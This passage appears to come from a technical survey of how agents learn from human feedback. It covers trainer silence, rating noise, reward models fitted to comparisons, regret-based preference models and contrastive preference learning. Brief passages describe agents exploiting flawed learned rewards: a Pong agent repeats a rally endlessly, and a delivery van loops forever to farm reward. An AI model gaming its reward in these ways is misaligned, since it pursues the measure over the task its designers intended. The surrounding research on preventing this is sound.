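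Volunteers trained a cartoon dog to chase off rats that approached from 12 points around the screen, and could reward, punish or do nothing after each move. In 125 of 227 sessions, the trainer usually rewarded correct moves and stayed silent after wrong ones. In 93 sessions, the trainer responded to most moves of both kinds. In only six sessions did the trainer usually punish wrong moves and stay silent after correct ones, and in the other three the trainer hardly responded at all.

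Loftin and colleagues describe a trainer with three probabilities. The trainer misjudges an action with probability ε, stays silent after an action that seems right with probability μ₊, and stays silent after one that seems wrong with probability μ₋. Then

- P(silence | right action) = (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋
- P(silence | wrong action) = εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋

For a trainer who mostly uses rewards, with ε = 0.1, μ₊ = 0.1 and μ₋ = 0.9, silence follows a right action 18 percent of the time and a wrong one 82 percent, so each silence multiplies the odds that the action was wrong by about 4.6. An explicit "good" from the same trainer multiplies the odds that the action was right by 9, so silence carries a good part of the information of a key press. If μ₊ and μ₋ are equal, silence carries no information. A program that assumes the opposite kind of trainer treats every silent rejection as approval.

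The program can avoid that mistake by learning the trainer's habits during training. Once explicit ratings have shown the right move in a few situations, it can check how often the trainer was silent after right and wrong moves there, and use those rates to interpret silence in other situations. In online studies, programs that modelled silence needed less feedback to learn than programs that treated feedback as a number.

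The mix of habits varies a lot between groups. In a later round with paid online workers, trainers responded to most right and most wrong moves in over 80 percent of sessions. Loftin and colleagues had recruited some of the earlier volunteers from dog-training forums, which may explain why so many of them relied on rewards. The paid workers also earned a bonus if their agent did well. A program that always interpreted silence the same way would have worked for only one of the groups.

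It might seem easier to tell trainers what silence will mean. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping with Human Teachers*, tried this with 26 people who watched videos of Pac-Man and could mark each move as correct or bad. Without special instructions, they were silent about 30 percent of the time. The researchers then told half of them that Pac-Man would take silence as approval and the other half that it would take silence as criticism, and showed them mirrored versions of the same videos. An Advise agent learned from each set of ratings, and its average score over 1,000 games measured their quality:

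| Source of the ratings | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People, no instruction about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means "good" | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means "bad" | 459 | 410 |

People who were told that silence meant approval lost most of their advantage, while telling people that it meant disapproval changed little. The agent did best when it counted silence as approval, even with teachers who had been told it meant disapproval. Cederborg and colleagues suspected that the videos were partly responsible. Pac-Man played much better in them than a random player would, so labelling every move "good" would also have helped the agent.

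The human teachers also outperformed the simulated one. They accepted any move that led to a win, while the simulated teacher criticised every move that departed from a single winning strategy. Many experiments in this field use simulated teachers because they are cheap, and this result suggests that such experiments can underestimate real trainers as well as overestimate them.

### More praise than criticism

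Isbell and colleagues had already noticed a surplus of praise in the feedback people gave Cobot. In 2008, Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal found the same surplus and identified part of the reason for it. As Cederborg and colleagues recount, people used the rating button to encourage the learner as well as to judge it. When Thomaz and Breazeal added a separate button for encouragement, people used the rating button less to encourage and the agent learned better. Trainers can also give ratings for what they hope the agent is about to do.

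In an experiment by Knox and Stone, 17 percent of trainers kept praising a Tetris agent that was playing terribly. Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025) cite this result in *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* and test whether a cute robot makes the problem worse. Fourteen people rated recordings of a robot arm moving a soft toy, half of them successes and half obvious failures. A tablet on the robot showed either a cute face with large, low-set eyes or a plainer one with small eyes. People gave the cute robot 2.65 positive ratings for each negative one, compared with 1.71 for the plain robot.

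That difference could easily be due to chance (one-sided p = 0.061). A gripper also broke partway through the study, and people's opinions depended on which face they saw first. Loftin and colleagues had tested a similar idea with far more people and found little difference. Their paid workers trained a dog, a robot, a snake or an arrow, and responded explicitly to most wrong moves in 85 to 88 percent of sessions, whichever one they trained. The firmer result from Eggers and colleagues is that even the plain robot got much more praise than criticism, although half of its attempts had failed.

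They also tried a version of TAMER that randomly turns some praise into criticism when the trainer keeps praising bad actions. It did better than ordinary TAMER in a small grid game when two thirds of the feedback was positive. But it uses the task's own reward function to recognise bad actions, and a designer who has a reliable reward function has much less need of a trainer. The changes in interpretation that protect against positive circuits, such as learning from the advantage, don't have this problem.

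Trainers don't always give more praise than criticism. In the Deep COACH experiments, two expert trainers gave mostly negative ratings early on, because the agent did little worth praising.

### Wrong ratings

With enough ratings, random mistakes cancel out. Li, Das and Taylor (2024) showed this in *CANDERE-COACH* by using a program as the teacher and flipping some of its ratings at random. With unlimited feedback, Deep COACH slowly learned to balance a pole on a cart even when 40 percent of the ratings were wrong. When feedback was limited, its performance rose and then collapsed.

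Their remedy is a second network that learns to predict the teacher's ratings, which helps identify ratings that don't fit. If 30 percent of the ratings are wrong, the program keeps the 70 in each batch of 100 that are closest to the network's predictions. It also reverses some of the ratings furthest from the predictions and uses those, since reversing a wrong "good" gives a correct "bad". Both the agent and the network then learn from the cleaned batch.

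When 30 percent of the ratings were wrong, this method succeeded on the pole task, a small maze with a locked door, and a simulated spacecraft landing. At 40 percent, it still beat Deep COACH, but learning was unstable on the pole task and it no longer landed the spacecraft reliably.

The network needs a few ratings that are known to be correct before it can judge the others, and in the pole task it needed 25 to 40. When it was trained on 25 and never retrained, about 70 percent of the ratings it passed were correct, the same as before filtering. Retraining it as the agent learned raised this to about 95 percent. When Li and colleagues instead started the network on ratings that included errors, the method still worked with 10 or 20 percent of them wrong but began to fail at 30 percent.

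An expert could probably supply 40 careful ratings, but the assumptions about the errors are harder to meet. The program needs the error rate in advance, and every rating must be equally likely to be wrong. People who praise too much violate this second assumption because they make more mistakes in one direction. Cederborg and colleagues point out that someone who has misjudged a move once is probably more likely to misjudge it again, and a filter can't easily distinguish a consistent mistake from a real preference. Li and colleagues did not test human teachers.

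### Faces, voices and brain signals

People also react to an agent without pressing anything. They frown, raise their voices or notice a mistake before they have decided to report it. A program that could use these reactions would get feedback with almost no effort from the trainer, but it would first have to decode them, which adds errors.

Learning from facial expressions usually takes two stages. First, a camera records people's faces as they watch an agent whose rewards the researchers already know, and a network learns to predict from the expressions how well the agent is doing. The network's predictions can then serve as feedback for another agent. However, these predictions don't identify what the person was reacting to. A smile may mean approval, amusement at a blunder, or that someone else has walked into the room.

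One advantage of tone of voice is that it comes with words. Knierim, Mitra and colleagues (2024), in *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning*, asked 14 people to guide a small on-screen vehicle to its goal using only "yes" and "no", spoken as if to a two-year-old. A second participant, who could hear them but couldn't see the goal or the obstacles, steered the vehicle, but the speakers believed that a program was listening to how they spoke.

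The teachers said "yes" more often than "no", but they said "no" louder. Loudness differed between the two words for 13 of the 14 teachers, so a program could use volume to check whether it had understood the word. Across the whole group, loudness was not reliably related to how good or bad an action was (its advantage). The two were weakly related for three teachers, and for one of those three the relation ran in the opposite direction.

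Adding tone of voice to TAMER's ratings still helped with three of the four teachers whose recordings were complete enough to test. Knierim and colleagues first normalised each person's voice against a passage they had read aloud, because people differ in how loudly they normally speak. In a second test, one person talked while playing three Atari games, and a program that learned from the recordings scored higher in all three games when the speech was included. In Space Invaders, its score rose from about 1,235 to 1,781. The program used both the words and the pitch, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from tone.

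Researchers use a cap of electrodes to look for an *error-related potential*, a small change in the brain's voltage that appears within about half a second of someone noticing a mistake. A classifier trained on the wearer's own brain activity labels each action as an error or not. The signal is quick and requires no deliberate response, but it shows at most that an action was wrong, not what would have been better, and the cap needs fitting and calibration.

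Under Advise's formula, if a decoder of people's reactions were right 70 percent of the time, the agent would need three more labels for an action than against it to be 93 percent sure that the action was right. A single key press that is right 90 percent of the time gives nearly the same confidence. Decoded reactions may still be worth using because people produce them constantly, provided that the decoder's mistakes are independent of one another.

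### Fifty untrained trainers

In *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) note that most earlier studies of live feedback had fewer than ten trainers, often including the researchers themselves. For their own study, they recruited 50 adults who knew nothing about the algorithms or the tasks. Participants kept the mouse pointer over a scale and moved it up or down as their opinion changed, instead of pressing keys. This gave the program a score for every decision.

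When trainers score continuously, they are rarely silent, and their delay is easier to correct for. The researchers shifted all scores back by a fixed time, two seconds in Bowling and one second in the other tasks, after trying out the scoring themselves. The program adds each score to the task's own reward and runs ordinary reinforcement learning on the sum, with a γ of 0.99. It therefore treats praise as reward, so the danger of positive circuits should apply. The task's own rewards may have reduced that danger, because the agent lost a point for every step in the two maze tasks.

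The three tasks were:

- **Bowling**, in a simplified version where the agent chooses the ball's starting position, when it should curve and in which direction.
- **Find Treasure**, in which the agent searches a maze that it can see only as it explores, within 15 seconds.
- **Hide-and-Seek**, in which it chases a moving opponent through a similar maze.

Each person gave feedback for ten minutes (five in Bowling, according to a later paper from the same laboratory). Meanwhile, a second network learned to predict the person's score from what the agent saw and did. After the person stopped, this network supplied the scores for another ten minutes of training.

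Zhang, Ji and colleagues compared the results with plain reinforcement learning from the task's own rewards, with a version of Deep TAMER adapted to continuous movements, and with an expert-written dense reward. The dense reward encouraged the agent to explore until the target came into view and then to approach it.

In Bowling, all the methods did about equally well. In the mazes, the agents with human trainers had success rates up to 30 percent higher than plain reinforcement learning, and they reached its final level in half the time. Averaged over all 50 trainers, their lead over Deep TAMER was as much as 40 percentage points. The expert reward still did better, though agents taught by the 15 people with the best scores on cognitive tests came close to it. Part of the benefit seems to have come from better exploration. After two minutes of feedback, the agents in Find Treasure were uncovering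 the maze faster than the agents without a trainer, but this lead disappeared later in training.

The comparison with plain reinforcement learning is the most informative, because the two methods differ only in the human scores and the network that imitates them. Deep TAMER received good-or-bad ratings and had no access to the task's rewards, so its poor results in the mazes can't be attributed to the type of feedback alone. The evidence that the imitating network helps is weaker, because the researchers showed that its scores looked sensible on new examples but reported no comparison with agents that continued without it.

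Before training, the participants took six short tests of abilities such as aligning objects by eye, reacting quickly, predicting a ball's path and recognising a maze from a video. People who did better overall trained better agents. The strongest predictors were two spatial tests, mentally rotating shapes and finding the piece that fits another. In Hide-and-Seek, quick reactions were also associated with success, probably because when the opponent keeps moving, a slow trainer's score is applied to the wrong action. Teaching experience may matter too. In the voice study by Knierim and colleagues, people whose jobs involved teaching got the vehicle to its goal in fewer steps.

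### Standards that change

A network that imitates a trainer's scores has trouble when the trainer's standards change. Early in Find Treasure, a person may reward an agent just for leaving its corner, but a few minutes later may see the same wandering as a waste of time. The virtual-dog experiment had already shown that people judge a step against earlier behaviour. Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, re-examined the recordings of the 50 trainers and found short clips from different times that looked nearly identical but had very different scores.

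They took this as evidence of drift, and it is consistent with drift. But each clip contained only three images, whereas the trainer had watched the whole attempt. An agent crossing a corridor for the first time can look the same in three images as one crossing it for the fifth time, even if the two deserve different scores.

The fix keeps the order of the scores and discards their absolute level. Suppose a trainer gives exploring 0.6 and standing still 0.2 in the first minute, then 0.1 and −0.3 in the eighth. A network trained to predict the scores learns averages of 0.35 and −0.05, and in its training data standing still in the first minute scores higher than exploring in the eighth. Within each minute, though, exploring scores 0.4 higher than standing still.

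Pref-GUIDE therefore compares clips only within the same five-second window, when the trainer's standard has had little time to change. Each window holds ten clips, which make 45 pairs. In each pair, the clip with the higher score counts as better, unless the scores differ by less than 5 percent of the scale, in which case the program records a tie. A *reward model*, a network that predicts the reward a person would assign, learns from these pairs and replaces GUIDE's stand-in after the person leaves. Performance dropped when Ji and Chen removed either the short windows or the ties.

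For the 15 trainers with the best test results, the new reward models beat GUIDE's stand-in on all three tasks. Across all 50 trainers, they did slightly worse than the stand-in in Find Treasure. Comparing nearby scores can correct for a trainer whose standard shifts over time, but not for one who wasn't paying attention.

Ji and Chen's second version handles such trainers by vote. Each of the 50 reward models compares every pair of clips, and their average preference becomes the label for a new reward model. If the models are split, the label is close to a tie. This version did best for both groups of trainers. In the two mazes it even beat the expert-written reward, which GUIDE's designers had treated as an upper limit. Putting everyone's comparisons into one training set worked better in Bowling but worse in the mazes, where the trainers' contradictory judgements did more damage. However,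 the vote in each maze required ten minutes from each of 50 people, more than eight hours in all.

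## Learning a reward function from comparisons

Pref-GUIDE derives comparisons from a trainer's scores. A trainer can also give comparisons directly, by watching two short segments of behaviour and choosing the better one. A program then fits a reward model to these choices, and the agent learns from the model by ordinary reinforcement learning, as it would from a reward function written by a programmer.

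The reward model saves the trainer time because, after learning from a few hundred or a few thousand comparisons, it can score every step the agent takes, including steps no person has seen.

### From two clips to a reward

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, set out the loop that most later work follows:

1. The agent acts, and the reward model predicts a reward for every step. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the sum of these rewards.
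2. The program picks pairs of segments from the agent's recent behaviour and shows each pair to the trainer as two short films.
3. The trainer chooses the left film, the right film, "tie" or "can't tell". The program stores every answer except "can't tell".
4. The program refits the reward model to the stored answers, and the agent continues learning from the new version.

The steps run at the same time, so the trainer keeps seeing the agent's current behavior.

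Fitting the reward model requires a rule that connects rewards to choices. Let R₁ and R₂ be the sums of the predicted rewards over the two segments. The *Bradley-Terry model*, which dates from 1952, gives the probability that the trainer prefers the first segment as

P(1 ≻ 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

Chess ratings work the same way. The difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. The formula is the two-option case of a more general rule of choice from psychology.

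The program adjusts the reward model to reduce the *cross-entropy loss*, summed over all stored answers:

loss = −[μ₁ ln P(1 ≻ 2) + μ₂ ln P(2 ≻ 1)].

If the trainer picked the first segment, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. If the trainer picked the second, μ₁ is 0 and μ₂ is 1. For a tie, both are one half.

Suppose the predicted rewards add up to 2 for the first segment and 1 for the second. Then P(1 ≻ 2) is about 0.73. The loss is −ln 0.73 ≈ 0.31 if the trainer picks the first segment and −ln 0.27 ≈ 1.31 if the trainer picks the second. Suppose also that the program could adjust the two sums directly, with a learning rate of 0.5. If the trainer picked the second segment, the less likely answer, one update would move each sum by 0.5 × 0.73 ≈ 0.37, to 1.63 and 1.37. The predicted probability for the first segment would fall to 0.57, and the loss for the same answer would fall to 0.84. If the trainer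 picked the first segment instead, the update would move each sum by only 0.13. In practice the reward model is a network, so each update also changes the predicted reward for steps that look similar.

Trainers sometimes press the wrong key, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that one answer in ten is random. This changes the 0.73 to 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.05 ≈ 0.71. The less likely answer then has a probability of at least 5 percent, however far apart the two sums are, so a single mistake can't add more than about 3 to the loss.

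The formula depends only on the difference between the sums, so adding the same amount to the reward for every step doesn't change the predictions for segments of equal length. The answers therefore don't fix the zero point of the reward, and the program has to set it in some other way. Christiano and colleagues shifted the predicted rewards to an average of zero. The choice of zero point can determine whether an agent ever finishes its task.

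### The experiments of 2017

Researchers had taught agents through comparisons before 2017, but mostly on small problems or with features that a programmer had picked by hand. Christiano and colleagues used deep networks on simulated robots with many joints and on Atari games played from screen images. They hid each task's true reward from the agent and used it only to measure the results.

| | Simulated robots | Atari games |
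|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 8 | 7 |
| Human comparisons per task | 700 | 5,500 |
| Length of each clip | 1.5 seconds | 1.7 seconds |
| Compared with training on the true reward | Nearly as good on every task, but less stable | As good or better on some games, clearly worse on others |

Most of the trainers were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. They took three to five seconds per comparison, so a task needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of their time. The trainers saw less than 1 percent of the agent's behaviour. In Atari, they compared 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips, or 275,000 steps out of about 50 million. For the games, Christiano and colleagues estimated costs of about $36 for labour at the US minimum wage and $25 for computing.

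They also trained agents with a scripted judge that always picked the clip with the higher true reward. On the robot tasks, human feedback was between half as efficient and equally efficient, except that a four-legged robot called Ant learned better from people, apparently because the instructions told them to prefer clips in which it stood upright. Human feedback also worked better in the driving game Enduro. An agent that explores at random rarely overtakes a car and so rarely earns points, but the contractors rewarded any progress towards overtaking. In Q\*bert, where short clips are confusing, the agent trained by people never got past the first level.

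The human results come from a single run per task, and one of the researchers gave the feedback for two of the robot tasks. The contractors also followed fairly detailed rules about what counted as good, such as how far right the robot's centre had moved. The experiments therefore show that comparisons can convey a known goal with little human effort. It is harder to measure whether they can convey a goal that nobody has written down. The researchers tried this by teaching a one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 of their own comparisons in less than an hour, and they judged the result by watching it.

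The trainer also had to keep comparing behaviors throughout training. When the reward model learned only from early comparisons, the agent sometimes exploited gaps in what the model had learned. In Pong, one agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and repeated the same rally endlessly.

Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons over scores because people were more consistent when comparing than when scoring. They tested the choice with perfect simulated answers. Comparisons worked much better for the robots, whose rewards varied widely in size. In Atari, where the program reduced every reward to its sign, neither method was consistently better.

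### Choosing what to ask

Many answers do little to improve the reward model because it can already predict them. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained three reward models, each on a different random sample of the answers. They drew about ten candidate pairs of clips for every pair they showed, and kept those for which the three models' predictions differed most. For example, a pair is more useful to show if the models put the left clip's chance of winning at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 than if they put it at 0.55, 0.5 and 0.45. In the second case, all three predict that the clips are about equally good, and the answer would be close to random.

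Disagreement is a rough guide to how much an answer will teach. *Expected information gain* is more exact. It is the uncertainty of the models' average prediction minus the average uncertainty of their separate predictions, measured in bits. With two models and two candidate pairs, the two measures can point in different directions:

| | Model A | Model B | Disagreement (variance) | Expected information |
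|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.040 | 0.12 bits |
| Pair 2 | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.029 | 0.17 bits |

The models' predictions differ more for pair 1, but asking about pair 2 would be more informative. Model A predicts the answer for pair 2 with near certainty, so an unexpected answer would nearly rule out that model.

Some information makes no difference to what the agent does. Christiano and colleagues wrote that the program would ideally choose questions by the expected value of the information, but they left that to later work. Their own method, which chose pairs of clips by how much the models disagreed about them, was not clearly worth using, since on some tasks the agents learned better from random pairs. One possible reason is that the models disagree most about odd clips, which may show situations the agent will rarely meet again.

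Clip length also matters. Single frames worked much worse than clips of one or two seconds. The reward model learned more from each longer clip but less per frame, and people needed some time to understand even a short clip. Christiano and colleagues chose the shortest length at which viewing time grew in proportion to the clip, so that trainers spent little of their time working out what was happening.

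Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, found a similar trade-off in a method that has no reward model. The method collects several votes on each pair of segments and converts the share of votes into a difference in quality, so that 73 percent of the votes means a difference of 1. It then uses these differences to adjust the policy directly. This requires estimating how likely the new policy is to produce a segment relative to the old one, by multiplying together one ratio per action. If each ratio is 1.05, the product is 1.6 after 10 actions and about 130 after 100, so long segments make the estimate unstable. With short segments, the judge must guess what would have happened next, and that guess matters more. With a discount γ of 0.99, it carries 91 percent of its full weight after a 10-step segment but 37 percent after a 100-step segment. In a small simulated test, results were worse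 when segments were too short or too long.

### Asking people less often

Comparisons are more expensive on a physical robot, which can't produce thousands of clips overnight. One way to need fewer of them is to start from a rough reward function. *Residual Reward Models*, the project whose volunteers taught a robot to open a window with 400 answers, adds a learned correction to a reward that a designer has written in advance:

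r(s, a) = r_prior(s, a) + r_residual(s, a).

For example, the prior might reward the robot for moving its hand towards the window handle. The trainer's answers then only have to teach what the prior leaves out or gets wrong. Earlier work treated this kind of rough reward as a second goal that competed with the trainer's preferences, so someone had to balance the two by hand. Other methods start the agent from demonstrations.

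A program can also answer in the trainer's place. *SPEAR* (2026) uses vision-language models, which take images and text as input, to compare a robot's attempts. These models make mistakes and each query costs money, so the designer still has to decide which pairs are worth asking about. *SPEAR* also points out that many systems and benchmarks for learning from comparisons use a scripted teacher that computes its answers from the true reward. A low number of comparisons in such a study is weak evidence that a person would need to give only a few.

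### What people compare

The Bradley-Terry model needs a score for each segment. Christiano and colleagues used the *partial return*, the sum of the rewards inside the segment. They asked contractors to judge segments in much the same way, telling them to "select the one in which better things happen" and to consider only what they saw.

In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues doubted that people normally judge clips by their partial return. Suppose a delivery van loses one point per step and is five steps from its destination. In one clip it drives two steps towards the destination, and in the other it drives two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the formula predicts that people are equally likely to choose either, although almost anyone would prefer the first.

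Knox and colleagues proposed scoring a segment by its *regret*, which measures how much the agent lost by not acting perfectly:

regret = V\*(start) − [partial return + V\*(end)].

V\* is the state value under the best possible policy. From five steps away, perfect driving is worth −5.

| The van drives | Partial return | V\* at the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps towards the destination | −2 | −3 | −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 |
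| Two steps away | −2 | −7 | −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 |

With negative regret as the score, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that people choose the first clip 98 percent of the time.

Regret is also the negative of the sum of the advantages of the actions in the clip. These advantages compare each action with the optimal policy, whereas COACH assumes that trainers compare it with the agent's current policy. When outcomes depend on chance, the sum measures how good the decisions were, regardless of luck. For example, buying a lottery ticket that wins has a high partial return, but it may still have been a bad decision.

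Knox and colleagues proved that, with unlimited answers about every possible pair, regret-based preferences always identify a reward function whose optimal policies are correct. Preferences based on partial return don't guarantee this. Suppose an agent can play safe for 0 or take a gamble that is equally likely to win some amount or lose 10. The gamble is worth taking if the win is 11 but not if it is 9. In both cases, a trainer who always picks the higher partial return ranks winning above playing safe and playing safe above losing, so the answers can't show whether the agent should gamble. The open zero point can also change which policy is best. Raising the van's reward per step from −1 to +1 would make it best to avoid its destination forever, but wouldn't change any comparison between clips of equal length.

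To test the two models on people, they recruited participants online and taught them a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each step cost a dollar or two. Coins and roadblocks changed the total by small amounts. After filtering out people who hadn't understood the game, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The regret model predicted these preferences better, with an average cross-entropy loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing.

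A loss of 0.57 means the model assigned people's actual answers a typical probability of about 57 percent, compared with 54 percent for partial return and 50 percent for guessing. Neither model predicts individual choices well, although answers of "same" raise the loss of both.

The difference had more effect on what the agent learned. With only about 20 to 90 preferences, the regret model led to near-perfect driving more often than the partial-return model did. With several hundred or more, both models always did. Knox and colleagues had even collected some of the data specifically to help the partial-return model, which led to worse driving than a random policy without that data. However, the map was small enough for a computer to work out V\* accurately, which is much harder for a robot with a camera.

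### When an advantage is mistaken for a reward

If people judge by regret, it is puzzling that programs built on partial return work so well. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation. Such a program fits a number to each step so that their sums predict people's choices. If the choices depend on advantages, the program is using estimates of advantages as rewards.

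With exact advantages, the mistake is harmless. The best action in every state has an advantage of 0 and all others are negative, so an agent that maximises the sum of advantages still behaves optimally. It also learns faster, because it gets immediate feedback on each move. In the delivery example, each step towards the destination now earns 0 and each step away earns −2.

Errors in the estimates cause the problem, especially errors in the zero point. Suppose every estimate is 0.1 too high. The best step then earns +0.1, and five of them take the van to its destination for a total of 0.5. Driving back and forth earns 0.1 − 1.9 = −1.8 per lap, so the van still finishes. If the estimates are 1.5 too high, each lap earns 1.5 − 0.5 = +1, and the van will never arrive. This is the same positive circuit as in the ledge example. If the estimates are too low, the agent instead ends the task even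 when it should continue.

Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 simulated runs on small grids. In each run, they compared an agent that treated the estimates as rewards with one that took the action with the highest estimate in each state. The two agents performed differently in 75 runs. The researchers had predicted which agent would do better based on whether the best loop's total was positive or negative and whether the task called for finishing, and they were right in 73 of those 75 runs.

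A partial remedy is to include clips that continue after the task has ended and to fix the reward at 0 for every step after the end. A wrong zero point then shifts the total reward of a clip with three real steps more than that of a clip with one real step and two steps of waiting. This changes the predicted choices, so the fitting can correct the error. Choosing the action with the highest estimate avoids the problem altogether and requires no further reinforcement learning.

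For chatbots, it often makes no practical difference whether the number is treated as a reward or an advantage. A segment is usually a single answer, and training treats each answer as a separate task. Because later answers aren't considered, the program behaves the same way in both cases.

### Learning without a reward model

If preferences reveal advantages, a program could learn the policy from them directly. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, worked out how. They start from a version of reinforcement learning that also gives the agent a bonus for keeping its choices varied, with a weight α. Under this version, the best policy π\* and the advantage determine each other:

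A\*(s, a) = α ln π\*(a | s).

A good action is a likely one, and a bad action is an unlikely one. When this expression replaces the advantage in the regret model, the reward disappears from the formula. If α and γ are both 1, what remains is simple. The score of a segment is the product of the probabilities that the policy gives to its actions, and

P(1 ≻ 2) = product₁ / (product₁ + product₂).

Suppose the policy gives the two actions in the preferred segment probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, and those in the other segment 0.6 and 0.5. Multiplying the probabilities within each segment gives 0.2 and 0.3, so the formula gives the trainer's choice a probability of 0.4 and a loss of 0.92. Training makes the actions in the preferred segment more likely and those in the other segment less likely. If the two products swap values, the probability of the trainer's choice rises to 0.6 and the loss falls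 to 0.51. Direct preference optimisation, a common way to train chatbots, is the special case in which the two segments are answers to the same prompt.

With limited data, many policies fit the answers equally well, and some favour actions that appear in none of the clips. Hejna and colleagues reduced the risk of learning such a policy by giving less weight to the rejected clip, which keeps the policy closer to the behaviour in the data.

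Contrastive preference learning was tested on six simulated robot-arm tasks, using recordings of agents that succeeded about half the time. When the robot received exact positions instead of images, the method beat a standard method with a reward model on five of the six tasks. With images and only one comparison per segment, the two performed about equally on most tasks, but contrastive preference learning trained 1.6 times faster and used less than a quarter as many parameters. However, a program generated the preferences from estimated regret, so the data fitted the method's main assumption.

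The results with human preferences were mixed. Hejna and colleagues used existing sets of 100 or 500 comparisons for two simulated walking robots. Higher scores are better:

| Robot and number of human comparisons | Standard reward model | Reward model that considers the history | Contrastive preference learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, 100 | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
| Walker, 500 | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |
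| Hopper, 100 | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| Hopper, 500 | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |

The researchers suspect that the method did poorly on Walker because a single person had labelled the data according to rules planned in advance. If so, the method is sensitive to how people make their choices. Because they had so few answers, the researchers first trained a network to predict the person's preference between whole segments and then used it to label many more pairs. Later work has kept the basic approach. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025), for example, applies it to agents that must also behave safely.

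### When the trainer is wrong about the world

The regret model assumes that the person can recognise perfect play. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, objected that people often can't, and that this is one reason to build such agents. In their example, a robot on a grid should reach a treasure quickly. A person who wrongly believes that the left edge connects to the right edge prefers a clip in which the robot heads left, because they expect it to reappear beside the treasure. An agent that has a correct model of the grid, and assumes the person also knows the edge is a dead end, infers that there is a large reward on the left.

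Marklund and Van Roy proposed scoring a clip by its *bootstrapped return*, which is the partial return plus V(end), the person's estimate of what will follow. The program learns both the rewards and V from the person's choices. It can separate them because V counts only for the last state of a clip, while rewards count at every step. In the example, the program attributes the mistaken belief to V and still assigns the reward to the treasure. Similarly, someone who likes clips in which a chess player captures the queen may care only about winning. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) builds on this model of choice.

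Marklund and Van Roy proved that, under two assumptions about how a person's preferences relate to each other, the rewards in this model reflect the person's real goals even if the person's beliefs are wrong. The model also recovers a suitable reward if people judge by partial return, since V can then be zero everywhere. The tests used simulated choices, so they don't show whether people judge clips this way. Marklund and Van Roy also cite the 2017 experiments, in which the reward models assigned reward to behaviour that tended to precede a reward. This is weak evidence about people, because the clearest case came from the scripted judge, which used only the rewards inside the clip.

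Assmus and colleagues take a position in between. They assume that the judge can roughly predict how the agent on the screen will continue to behave, without knowing the best policy.

What people compare also depends on what someone asks them. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) returned to the delivery game and tried to shift people towards one way of judging. Showing people each clip's partial return or regret shifted their choices towards that measure. So did teaching them to calculate it, with ten people in each group. When people learned a measure in one game and then judged clips from another, only the training in partial return had a clear effect on their choices. Those taught regret reported more trouble staying focused. But the regret model already fitted untrained people's choices better than the partial return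 model fitted the choices of people trained in partial return.

Changing the question had a smaller effect. Each group of nine people answered one of three questions: "Which path do you prefer?", "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Only the question about immediate outcomes reliably shifted choices towards its target, partial return. In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, asking people which path they would rather start with shifted their choices towards regret, although the researchers had intended the question to favour a different measure.

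These results suggest that regret describes how people judge when they aren't told how to, at least in a game whose rules and rewards they have just learned. But the evidence comes from small groups and largely from the researchers who proposed the regret model. Their wording experiment also suggests that designers should choose the question and the formula together. Christiano and colleagues told people to judge only what happens in the clip, which probably suited their formula.

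### More than one kind of better

All of these models give a segment a single score, but a person may like one clip for its speed and the other for its care. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in which a robot arm had to move toast from a tray to a plate. In one attempt it used the spatula but dropped the toast, and in another it delivered the toast but handled it with its gripper, which is unhygienic. Disagreement about which attempt is better may then reflect different priorities rather than mistakes, and a single reward model can't separate the two.

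In this method, trainers name the criteria in their own words, such as "speed" or "carefulness", and pick a winner for each. One reward model learns all the criteria by taking the criterion's name as an additional input. Training applies the Bradley-Terry formula to each criterion separately and adds up the losses. Because the network already encodes some knowledge of language, it can treat "fast" and "speed" as related.

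The method keeps the scores separate rather than combining them into one reward. The policy learns from recorded attempts, each labelled with its scores on all the criteria, to reproduce the behaviour that goes with a given set of scores. The user then asks for high scores to get a good performance, and can change the request later without retraining. In a simulated task, the recordings showed a robot placing a nut quickly on the left peg but only slowly on the right one. When asked for the right peg and high speed, the robot placed the nut there faster than in any of the recordings.

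On four tasks with a real robot arm, including folding shorts and setting a table, the method did 38 percentage points better on average than the next best method, with 20 attempts per task. Part of the advantage could come from having more answers, so Torne and colleagues tested this in simulation by giving the single-verdict method as many answers as their own. The difference was then small on a task that required putting two objects into the right containers (84 and 79 percent success, with overlapping margins of error), but their method still did much better on the task with the two pegs.

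The method also collects more answers from each pair of attempts. For the toast task, trainers gave 1,477 answers about 295 pairs, or about five per pair, on criteria with 41 different names. They were about 50 percent faster per answer because they watched each pair only once. Judging a pair on five criteria still takes longer than giving one verdict, but the extra time is worthwhile when robot time is the bottleneck.

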